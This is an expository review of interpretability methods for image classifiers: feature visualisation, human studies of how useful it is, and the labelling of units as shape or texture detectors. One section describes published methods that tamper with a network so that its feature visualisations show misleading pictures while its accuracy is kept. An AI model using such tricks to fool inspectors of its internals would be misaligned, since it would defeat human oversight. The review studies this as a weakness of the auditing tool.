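Most of the statistics above come from existing photographs. If nearly all the grass in those photographs is both green and finely textured, they can't show which property excites the grass unit. A researcher may be able to avoid this problem by computing a new image that excites the unit strongly. This technique is called activation maximisation, and the resulting image is called a feature visualisation.

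### From noise to a picture

The objective, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes it, is to find the image

x* = arg max f(x)

where f(x) is the unit's activation on an image x. Training changes a network's weights to suit the images, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The program usually starts from random noise, calculates how the activation would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves all the pixels in the direction that raises it:

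x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

For example, a toy unit that receives only two pixels, p and q, might have an activation of 3p − q. If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 1. The slopes are 3 and −1, so a step of size η = 0.1 moves the pixels to 0.8 and 0.4 and raises the activation to 2. In a deep network the slopes change after every step, so the program finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might excite the unit more.

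For a convolutional unit, the researcher must maximise the activation either at one position or across the whole map. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly used the whole map. For a class such as "sheep", they prefer to maximise the class score rather than the probability that the network computes from it, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which may not make the image look like a sheep.

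Without further constraints, the synthesised image is full of noise and fine patterns that excite the unit but don't occur in real life. Olah's team thinks these patterns are closely related to adversarial images. Researchers suppress them with regularisers, constraints that favour more natural images. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, though this also weakens genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes build up. A stronger constraint limits the search to images that a trained generator can produce. The results look most like photographs, but it can be hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

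Olah's team ran 2,560 optimisation steps for most of their own pictures. Before each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which changes how quickly different patterns develop.

### Causes, correlates and variable names

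*Feature Visualization* argues for optimisation mainly on the grounds that it separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. In photographs, for example, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so a unit that responds only to eyes and a unit that needs the whole face could have the same top-activating images. Optimising an image to excite the unit favours adding the rest of the face only if doing so raises the activation.

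Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, applies this reasoning to unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1. The photographs that excited it most suggested that it detects dog heads, but it could instead have been detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The synthesised image combined a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, which favours the label "dog head".

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states the argument more strongly, claiming that feature visualization "establishes a causal link" because the optimiser added everything in the image to make the unit more active. This overstates the case, since parts of the image that don't affect the unit may keep their starting noise, and regularisers also add structure. Even a feature that the optimiser added because it excites the unit may raise the activation very little. If the grass unit's visualization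 shows fine green blades, the unit might respond strongly to the texture and only slightly to the green.

A single image can also suggest too narrow a label. The image synthesised for unit 143 in a middle layer of the same network seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Olah's team then generated several images at once, with a reward for differing from one another. Some had no eyes, so the team concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs supported the new label, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The team notes that the reward can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

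*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker claim. It compares studying a network to working out what a compiled program does without its variable names, and describes feature visualizations as essentially "automatic variable names for neurons". Olah's slides had already given a reason to use them this way: a picture is more memorable and informative than a label like "4b:409". Such a name can help a researcher keep track of a unit while studying its connections, even if the name is slightly wrong. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread adds that a variable ultimately gets its meaning from the operations that use it, so the name is only a starting point.

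### A noise unit whose best image is plain grey

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell a counterexample that Huszár published in 2017. If a unit responds to images of random noise, the image that maximises its activation may be a plain grey square.

For example, let v be the average squared difference between an image's pixels and mid-grey, scaled so that v is 1 for the noise images. Suppose the unit's activation is 1 − v/2, or zero if that is negative. A noise image gives 0.5, and a photograph with more contrast, say v = 4, gives zero. In a collection of noise images and ordinary photographs, only the noise would excite this unit. But gradient ascent would reduce v to 0, where the image is uniformly grey and the activation is 1.

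The grey square is the average of all noise images, but almost no noise image is close to it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each differs from grey by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the image's distance from grey is about σ√150,528, or 388σ, and this distance hardly varies from one noise image to the next.

The grey square is informative, since the unit in this example does respond to low contrast. But anyone who saw only the square wouldn't expect static to excite the unit. Leavitt and Morcos use the example to challenge the assumption that a visualization is representative of a unit's behaviour. They also warn against assuming that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, or that its behaviour is representative of the whole network. A picture of the unit's preferred input can't test either assumption.

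### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Huszár's unit is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how informative the pictures are for real units. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by asking people to predict activations in InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one unit and then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. One photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe or natural photographs.

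| Reference images | Participants | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that excite the unit most and nine that excite it least | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| The same, in a second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One that excites the unit most | 23 | 64% | 73% |

Guessing gives 50%, and people who saw no references did little better. The synthetic images were therefore informative, but photographs, which the team had intended only as a baseline, were more informative. When people answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Results were similar whether the team chose units at random or picked ones that looked especially interpretable, so an unlucky choice of units doesn't explain the gap.

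Photographs had an advantage in this test because the images participants judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, which is reasonable. But the test doesn't cover the claim about causes. Someone who wrongly believed that the grass unit detects green would usually pick the right photograph, because green and fine texture occur together in both the references and the photographs to be judged.

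### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested causal understanding by asking people to predict the effect of changing an image. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited an InceptionV1 unit and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

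The study involved 323 people recruited online and two of its authors, who served as experts. The main comparison had five conditions with 50 online participants each, and every participant judged units from nine layers. The team also calculated the score someone would get by following a simple rule that ignores the unit.

| Basis for the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
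| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the more uniform area | 63% |

Synthetic images raised accuracy by 7 percentage points over no references and by 4 points over the better rules, but they had no significant advantage over photographs. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, because the two experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Individual answers agreed only moderately, and people did better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit.

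The experiment is good evidence that people learn little from these pictures about which part of a photograph causes an activation. It is weaker evidence about whether they learn which feature of that part is the cause, because a square that covers the grass hides both its colour and its texture. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of a fixed size limits the test's precision. The 2017 argument is that optimisation has the advantage of separating such features, so a closer test of it would show people one copy of the photograph with brown grass and one with blurred grass.

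### Networks built to produce false pictures

In both experiments the visualizations were at least related to the units' behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which they weren't. One method exploits the fact that a synthetic image is easy to tell from a photograph at every stage of its creation. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The team added a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the rest of the circuit works like this:

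B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a feather gives a value of 1 for D, which responds to doughnuts, and 8 for F, which responds to feathers. E is 1 because the image is a photograph, so B is 0, C is 8 and A is 8, the same as F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces an image of a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph for which E is 1.

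Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to change the visualizations of all units in the last layer of InceptionV1. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.5% of the time. Another method relies on synthetic images usually exciting units far more than photographs do. They modified a ResNet-50 layer by adding parts that stay at zero over the range of activations photographs produce. All 512 units then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy didn't change.

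This happens only if someone tampers with the network, so the team also looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary InceptionV1. They made a visualization for each class in the last layer, where the correct label is known. They then measured how similar each visualization's activations in every earlier layer were to those of photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

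The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. A synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

A label taken from such a picture can still be right despite this result. An image could activate the "cat" unit through unusual edges and textures and still correctly show that cat-like shapes excite it. But the result undermines using the picture to work out which earlier units normally contribute to that response. The check covered only units in the last layer, so pictures of units in the middle of the network could be better or worse.

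### What a maximum can't reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualization could guarantee. They assumed that a researcher knows the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, knows those activations (f_max and f_min), and wants to predict the activation on any other image. Always guessing the midpoint is wrong by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. They proved that no other method using the same information guarantees a smaller error, even if the researcher knows that a neural network computes the activation.

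Two units that each take a single input between 0 and 1 illustrate the idea behind the proof. The first unit's activation rises from 0 to 0.99 over the first hundredth of the input range, then slowly to 1. The second's rises slowly from 0 to 0.01, then to 1 over the last hundredth. Both activations are lowest at input 0 and highest at input 1, so the units' visualizations are identical. At an input of 0.5, their activations are about 0.995 and 0.005, so any single prediction is wrong by nearly 0.5 or more for at least one of them.

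For neural networks in general, seeing the images that excite a unit most and least doesn't guarantee that a researcher can tell even whether another image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees become possible if the researcher knows, for instance, that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes.

These worst-case results are compatible with those of Borowski and colleagues, whose participants used synthetic images to predict activations better than chance. Trained networks may contain few units like those in the proof, but nobody can tell from the visualization alone whether a particular unit is one of them. Tuning curves are less vulnerable because they record the activation at many points between the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always together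 with other methods.

### Newer attacks and clearer pictures

The fooling circuits add parts to the network that an inspector could find. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by changing only the weights. Activation maximisation starts from a predictable kind of noise, and the images it passes through on the way to a chosen target look nothing like photographs. The team retrained the network so that the gradients in this region always point towards the target. Each step then removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so at 10% per step, about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. A second training term kept activations on real images close to their original values.

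Researchers altered ResNet-50 so that the visualisation of its "wolf spider" unit resembled a Dalmatian, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.1%. They also retrained a weapon detector based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Afterwards, the visualisation of the detector's assault-rifle direction, a mixture of units that responded to assault rifles, resembled a penguin, yet the direction separated images of assault rifles from other images as well as before. The mathematical proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the ResNet-50 attack also succeeded with the usual regularisers.

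Both manipulations were detectable from the top-activating photographs. About 91 of the 100 photographs that most excited the rifle direction were the same before and after the attack, and none of the 100 showed this kind of penguin. For the spider unit, about 72 were the same. An earlier attack by Nanfack and others, which Bareeva and colleagues cite, changes the top-activating photographs, so this check isn't foolproof either.

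Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to make the pictures clearer in *VITAL*. They tested older methods by giving a network its own visualisations to classify. ResNet-50 assigned them to the intended class only 21% of the time with a standard method and 29% with a more recent one, even though the optimiser had been raising that class's score. Their own method adjusts the image until the activations in several layers are distributed as they are for a set of reference photographs, rather than maximising an activation. ResNet-50 put 99.9% of the resulting images in the right class. CLIP, which wasn't used to make them, recognised 66.6%, close to its 69.1% for real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also found the new images easier to interpret.

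Clearer pictures aren't necessarily better evidence about a unit. For a class, the reference photographs are random examples of that class, so an image that imitates their activations should look like the class whether or not the network relies on the features it shows. For a unit inside the network, the references are the crops that excite it most, which brings back the confounds that optimisation was meant to remove. To address this, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, since grass, for example, may accompany a bird's beak in many photographs without affecting a beak unit. The picture can be no more reliable than that estimate. A useful control would be to repeat the procedure with reference photographs that don't excite the unit. If the result still looked like a convincing picture of something, its clarity would be weak evidence about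 the unit.

### From the picture to a label

A researcher can label a feature visualization by eye or apply the same colour and edge statistics to it as to a photograph. Computed statistics are more repeatable, but they also depend on how the image was made. Blurring lowers the edge content of every visualization, whatever the unit responds to. Olah's team found that correcting for the usual correlations between colours produced quite different images, so the average hue can depend on that choice. Before calling the grass unit "green", a researcher should use the same settings and several random starts to visualize other units in the layer and the same unit before training. The statistics are evidence about the unit only if they differ from those of these controls.

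Even then, the picture supports only the claim that something like this pattern can excite the unit strongly. It doesn't show that the pattern is what usually excites the unit in photographs, that every part of it matters, or that nothing else would work as well. "Responds to fine green blades" is therefore a good hypothesis to test by recolouring and blurring photographs of grass.

A synthesised image of what excites a unit gives no evidence about the unit's causal role in the network, because the image is calculated using only the part of the network between the pixels and the unit. Two units could have identical incoming weights even though one raises the sheep score and the other lowers it. Their activations would be the same on every image, so their synthesised images would be the same too, and the label "supports the class sheep" would be right for only one of them. The units that output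 the class scores are an exception, since their role is already known.

The researchers who developed the method recognised this gap when they announced Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, writing that their work of the previous year had not explained how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Olah's slides give an example of such a connection. Removing a unit labelled as a detector of right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. We would expect this effect if the label were right, and the evidence would be even stronger if the network still recognised animals facing left.

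## Texture units and shape units

Much of the appeal of labels such as "texture unit" and "shape unit" comes from a well-known finding about whole networks. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested classifiers on images that combined the shape of an object from one category with the surface texture of another. The networks usually classified these images by texture, while people nearly always classified them by shape.

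### A cat with elephant skin

These pictures are called cue-conflict images. The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as "cat", "clock" and "truck". They also collected 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was many copies of the object together, such as bottles standing side by side.

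They combined the photographs by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its activations in a trained CNN resemble those for the object photograph, preserving the layout, and its Gram matrices resemble those for the texture photograph. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of categories, or 1,280 in all. They left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category, because these contain no conflict.

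The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Here n_shape is the number of images where the network's answer matches the shape, and n_texture is the number where it matches the texture. All other answers are excluded. A network whose answers match the shape on 60 images, the texture on 180 and neither on 960 has a shape bias of 60/240, or 25%.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
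| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Shape bias describes a network's answers, not the roles of its units. For example, a network might have two units, S, which outputs 1 for the outline of a cat, and T, which outputs 1 for elephant skin. Its cat score is 2S and its elephant score is 3T. For any image of a cat with elephant skin, the scores are 2 and 3, so the network answers "elephant" and its shape bias is zero, although half of its units respond to shape. If the weight on T were 1 instead of 3, the shape bias would be 100%, even though both units would respond to the same features as before.

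### From image pairs to unit counts

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to measure shape and texture inside the network. They used style transfer to redraw each photograph from the Pascal collection in the same five textures. A shape pair is one photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture.

For each unit i, they calculated the correlation between its activations on the first and second images of many pairs:

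ρᵢ = Cov(zᵢᵃ, zᵢᵇ) / √( Var(zᵢᵃ) Var(zᵢᵇ) )

Here zᵢᵃ and zᵢᵇ are the unit's activations on the two images. The correlation should be near 1 across shape pairs for a unit that responds to the outline of a horse, whatever its surface, and near 1 across texture pairs for a unit that responds only to a woven pattern.

To turn these correlations into unit counts, the team used a formula from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. The correlations of all N units in a layer are added to give a score s for shape and another for texture. A third score, for everything else, is set to the highest possible value, N. A softmax then divides up the layer:

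N_k = N · exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Islam and colleagues report 349 shape units and 692 texture units among the 2,048 units in the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The other 1,007 are in the "residual" group. They found 536 shape units and 477 texture units in a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which Geirhos and colleagues redrew every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting.

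### Shares of a total

The published formula can't have produced these numbers if the scores are sums. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a count of 349 would require a shape score 1.06 below the maximum of 2,048, and a count of 692 would require a texture score 0.38 below it. The average unit would then have a correlation above 0.999 for both kinds of pair. This is impossible, because a unit's activation can't depend almost entirely on texture and also hardly depend on it.

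The numbers do make sense if each score is the average correlation and the residual score is 1. Working backwards from the counts gives:

| | Average correlation | exp(s) | Share | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | −0.06 | 0.94 | 17.0% | 349 |
| Texture | 0.62 | 1.87 | 33.8% | 692 |
| Residual | 1 | 2.72 | 49.2% | 1,007 |

The value for shape is probably negative because the two images in a shape pair always have different textures. A unit that responds to only one of the five textures is therefore never active on both. For any unit that depends only on texture, the expected correlation across shape pairs is −1/4.

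If this reading is right, the formula yields "shape units" even for layers that have none. For a layer of 2,048 units that ignored both shape and texture, both correlations would be zero, and the formula would give 434 units of each kind. That is more shape units than the real ResNet-50 has. For a layer that responded only to texture, the shape correlation would be −0.25 and the texture correlation would be 1, and the formula would still give 256 shape units, or 12.5%.

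Islam and colleagues report 12.5% shape units and 42.2% texture units in the first stage of ResNet-50. That stage has 64 units, and 64 units that responded only to texture would get exactly those percentages after rounding down. BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, was credited with 276 shape units, barely above the minimum.

The figures of 349 and 692 are therefore shares of a total, not counts of identifiable units, because the formula never assigns a particular unit to a group. A layer in which half the units have a shape correlation of 1 and the rest have 0 gets the same share as a layer in which every unit has 0.5. Esser and colleagues needed only the shares to decide how much room to reserve for each concept in a second network, which separates the concepts mixed together in a layer. They state that single neurons help represent several concepts.

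Comparisons between versions of the same network are more informative. By the same backward calculation, training on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet raised the average shape correlation from −0.06 to 0.34 and lowered the texture correlation from 0.62 to 0.23. The shares are less useful for comparing architectures. In Islam and colleagues' counts, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet all have a shape share of 17% to 18%, although their shape biases range from 17% to 43%.

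An untrained network is a useful control here too. When Islam and colleagues followed ResNet-50 through training, the texture share started high and fell, while the shape share rose. A network can therefore have a high texture share without having learned it.

Network Dissection, which labels units by their overlap with outlined regions, found 499 texture units in the same ResNet-50, meaning identifiable units whose best match is a material, texture or colour. Both methods found more texture units in networks that see smaller patches, except that Network Dissection's count dropped for BagNet-9. Islam and colleagues take this as evidence that their estimates are faithful, and it suggests that both methods measure something related to texture.

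It doesn't show that they would pick out the same units. About 169 of the 692 units with the highest texture correlations would be among Network Dissection's 499 by chance, and the true overlap could be anything from none to all 499. Comparing the two lists would show the actual overlap for texture. The same comparison can't be made for shape because Network Dissection's image collection has no shape labels.

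### Keeping or removing the top-ranked units

The individual correlations can be used to rank units, although the formula itself doesn't label them. Islam and colleagues ranked the units in the last stage by how much information they shared across shape pairs, and again across texture pairs. They then froze the network and trained a read-out, a small extra network that uses the activations to predict which pixels belong to an object. A second read-out also predicted the object's class at each pixel.

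In one test, the read-out could use only the top-ranked texture units or the top-ranked shape units. It did better with texture units in the network trained on ImageNet and with shape units in the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

In another test, the team trained the read-out on all the units and then set some of them to zero. The scores are average IoUs, in per cent:

| Units set to zero | ImageNet network, object or background | ImageNet network, object class | Stylized network, object or background | Stylized network, object class |
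|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Top 300 for shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| Top 300 for texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| Top 300 residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that shape and texture matter more than whatever the residual units encode. The table supports this only weakly. In the ImageNet network, removing residual units lowered the class score by 10.9 points, compared with 12.9 for shape units and 13.3 for texture units. Removing residual units did more damage than removing texture units when the task was to tell objects from background. A comparison with removing 300 random units would help.

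Comparing the two networks is also risky. Their starting scores match those reported elsewhere in the paper for a one-layer read-out on the ImageNet network and a three-layer read-out on the stylized one. If the comparison used those read-outs, they may account for part of the difference between the networks.

The read-out tests show what information is available in the top-ranked units, but not whether the original classifier uses it. The read-out learned its own weights for a different task, and the classifier's final layer might give the same units very little weight. Finding out would require zeroing the units inside the classifier and measuring its class scores.

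### Suppressing one feature at a time

In more recent work, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the network-level finding itself. They criticise the experiments with cue-conflict images on three grounds. The texture in the images also carries colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so the networks get more texture than shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which are themselves shapes and may have biased them towards shape answers.

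Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

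| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that a standard ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, because its performance dropped most when local shape was disrupted. They also found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

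But the columns aren't directly comparable, because the edits differ in strength. By the team's measures, the texture filter at nearly the same setting left 52% of the texture in place, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. This difference must explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network independently of the missing shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

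Comparisons within a column are safer, and the texture column partly supports the older claim. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and a standard ResNet-50 lost 20%.

### Problems with the images and the score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether the two cues in these images are separate. Across classes, networks' accuracy at naming the texture was correlated with their accuracy on images containing only shape, such as silhouettes and edge drawings. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the textures contain shape information. The correlation isn't conclusive, because some classes may be easier to recognise from any cue, but the outlines plainly visible in some of the textures also support their interpretation.

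People found the textures hard to name as well. The team measured agreement among 88 participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. The team also made a new set of images that each showed only shape or only texture, and for these kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

The shape-bias formula is also flawed because it does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues score each cue separately as the average of 1/r across images, where r is the rank of the correct class among all the network's classes. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 on three images give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Texture preference is the texture score divided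 by the sum of the two scores. For ResNet-50, it was 0.49 on the new images and 0.77 on cue-conflict images.

These two figures measure different things. The new images show one cue at a time, so 0.49 means that ResNet-50 recognises shape alone about as well as texture alone. It doesn't measure which cue the model follows when the two conflict. The result also depends on the classes, since the team chose ten with distinctive shapes and ten others with distinctive textures. A different choice might shift the result in either direction.

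Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the background texture from cue-conflict images, leaving texture only inside the object's outline. Shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks. The increase was about as large as the one from training on stylized images, although the networks themselves were unchanged. Masking the background probably also makes the outline easier to see, so the higher scores may reflect stronger shape evidence as well as weaker texture evidence.

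They also devised a test that rewards shape recognition without penalising the use of texture. Each pair of images arranges the same 16 square patches in two ways, to show, say, a wolf and an elephant. A network scores a point only if it recognises both. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and the vision transformer EVA-CLIP scored 77.8%. Across all the networks, these scores correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so either measure accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

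Training on stylized images increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, found a similar gap using abstract shapes hidden in scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images identified 14.3% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and still grouped the images mainly by scene. The team's training method starts with blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured images, roughly as infants see, and sharpens them over time. It raised the figure to 36.2% and produced shape biases of about 0.9. A high shape bias can therefore accompany either a small or a large improvement in recognising shapes.

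### What remains of the original claim

The best defence of Geirhos and colleagues is that they claimed less than people often attribute to them. They attributed the texture bias of their ResNet-50 to the ImageNet photographs it was trained on, and did not conclude that CNNs must favour texture. When they trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The two papers agree on this point, since Burgert's team also found that training and subject matter affect which features a network relies on.

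Geirhos and colleagues had also anticipated some of the objections. They used only source photographs that all four networks classified correctly, so each cue was recognisable before the mixing. Even when asked to report the texture and ignore the shape, people still showed a substantial shape bias. In another control, where silhouettes were filled with texture on a white background, the networks' texture bias was weaker, as expected from the masking result.

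Some of the critics' figures support the original claim. Kim and colleagues report that, when ImageNet-trained CNNs could predict any of their classes, their predictions matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% on average. When predictions were limited to preselected classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Texture matches were more common in both tests, and the gap was wider when all classes were available. But in the first test about three-quarters of predictions matched neither cue, so the shape-bias formula summarises only a minority of them.

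BagNets give independent evidence that the local information in small patches can be enough to classify ImageNet photographs. BagNet-9 had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, but only 10.0% of images when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0% on the same two tests, but its poor anagram score suggests that it makes little use of the overall arrangement of parts. Whether to call the local information "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition.

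### A preference that changes with the surface

Research on the brain shows how a label can depend on the test images even when the formula stays the same. V4 is an area in the middle of the primate visual system where some neurons respond more to solid-looking objects and others to flat shapes. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, studied it through a neural network trained to predict activity recorded from three macaques. They calculated a solid–flat index for each of 3,048 sites in the model:

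index = (R_solid − R_flat) / max(R_solid, R_flat)

R_solid is the predicted response to a three-dimensional object, and R_flat is the predicted response to a flat version with the same outline. A positive index means that the site is predicted to respond more strongly to solid objects. The team first made the objects look solid with shading alone, then added surface textures like those in photographs. The index changed sign at 787 sites (25.8%), so a site labelled "solid" in the first test could be labelled "flat" in the second.

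The paper sometimes calls the sites neurons, but each site covers about 100 neurons, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of individual neurons switched. The result also counts every change of sign, however small. A site with responses of 0.52 to solid objects and 0.50 to flat ones has an index of 0.04, and a tiny change in either response could reverse its sign. Bian and colleagues observed such reversals among sites with an index between −0.1 and 0.1, and coloured those sites grey on some of their maps instead of assigning them to a category.

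Most sites kept their preference, and for some it became more distinct. One site had an index of 0.08 with shading and 0.38 with texture. "Prefers solid objects" would be a reasonable label for that site, because the preference held for both kinds of surface.

### What the label has to specify

The same word means different things in the studies of artificial networks:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
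| Geirhos and colleagues | All the contours of an object's 3D form, including those inside its outline | A region whose statistics are the same throughout |
| Islam and colleagues | The object's silhouette | In practice, whatever two images redrawn in the same texture share |
| Burgert and colleagues | Contours and spatial arrangement, of the whole object or its parts | Repeating patterns and fine detail |
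| Kim and colleagues | Geometric structure that doesn't repeat | A pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes |

Suppose a unit responds to bottle outlines about 30 pixels wide. In a photograph of a single bottle, it responds to shape under any of these definitions. In a photograph of a shelf crowded with bottles, the same outlines count as texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, and arguably under Kim and colleagues' too. "Responds to bottle outlines about 30 pixels wide" is a better label than "shape unit" or "texture unit" because it applies to both photographs.

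Islam's correlations are also less specific than their names suggest. The two images in a shape pair share everything that style transfer preserves, including the object's position and the layout of the background. A unit that responds to a horizon could have a high "shape" correlation without responding to any object's silhouette. One could check this by pasting the same object onto different backgrounds.

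A researcher who still wants to sort units into shape and texture should report both correlations for each unit, because a single ratio would hide which units show little consistent response to either. The researcher should also check that each label holds when the images are made another way, such as by filling silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, and should leave units close to the boundary unlabelled.

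All of this concerns the units' tuning. To test whether a group of "texture units" also has the causal role its name implies, a researcher could zero those units in the original classifier and give it an image of a cat with elephant skin. If the units have that role, the elephant score should fall more than when matched control units are zeroed, and the cat score should stay roughly the same.

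## Units that respond to several unrelated things

The labels discussed so far each give a unit one description, such as "dog head" or "texture", but no single description fits some units. Olah and colleagues found that unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The images they synthesised to activate it show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a property that cats and cars share. They call such units polysemantic.

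A unit that responds to one broad concept can look polysemantic if the available labels are too narrow. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring". It also responds to baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, but not to football fields, so "sports field" is a better label, though not an exact one. A unit can also respond to several views of one object. InceptionV1 has separate units for dog heads facing left and right, and later units that respond to either. The images that most activate these later units vary a lot, but all show dog heads.

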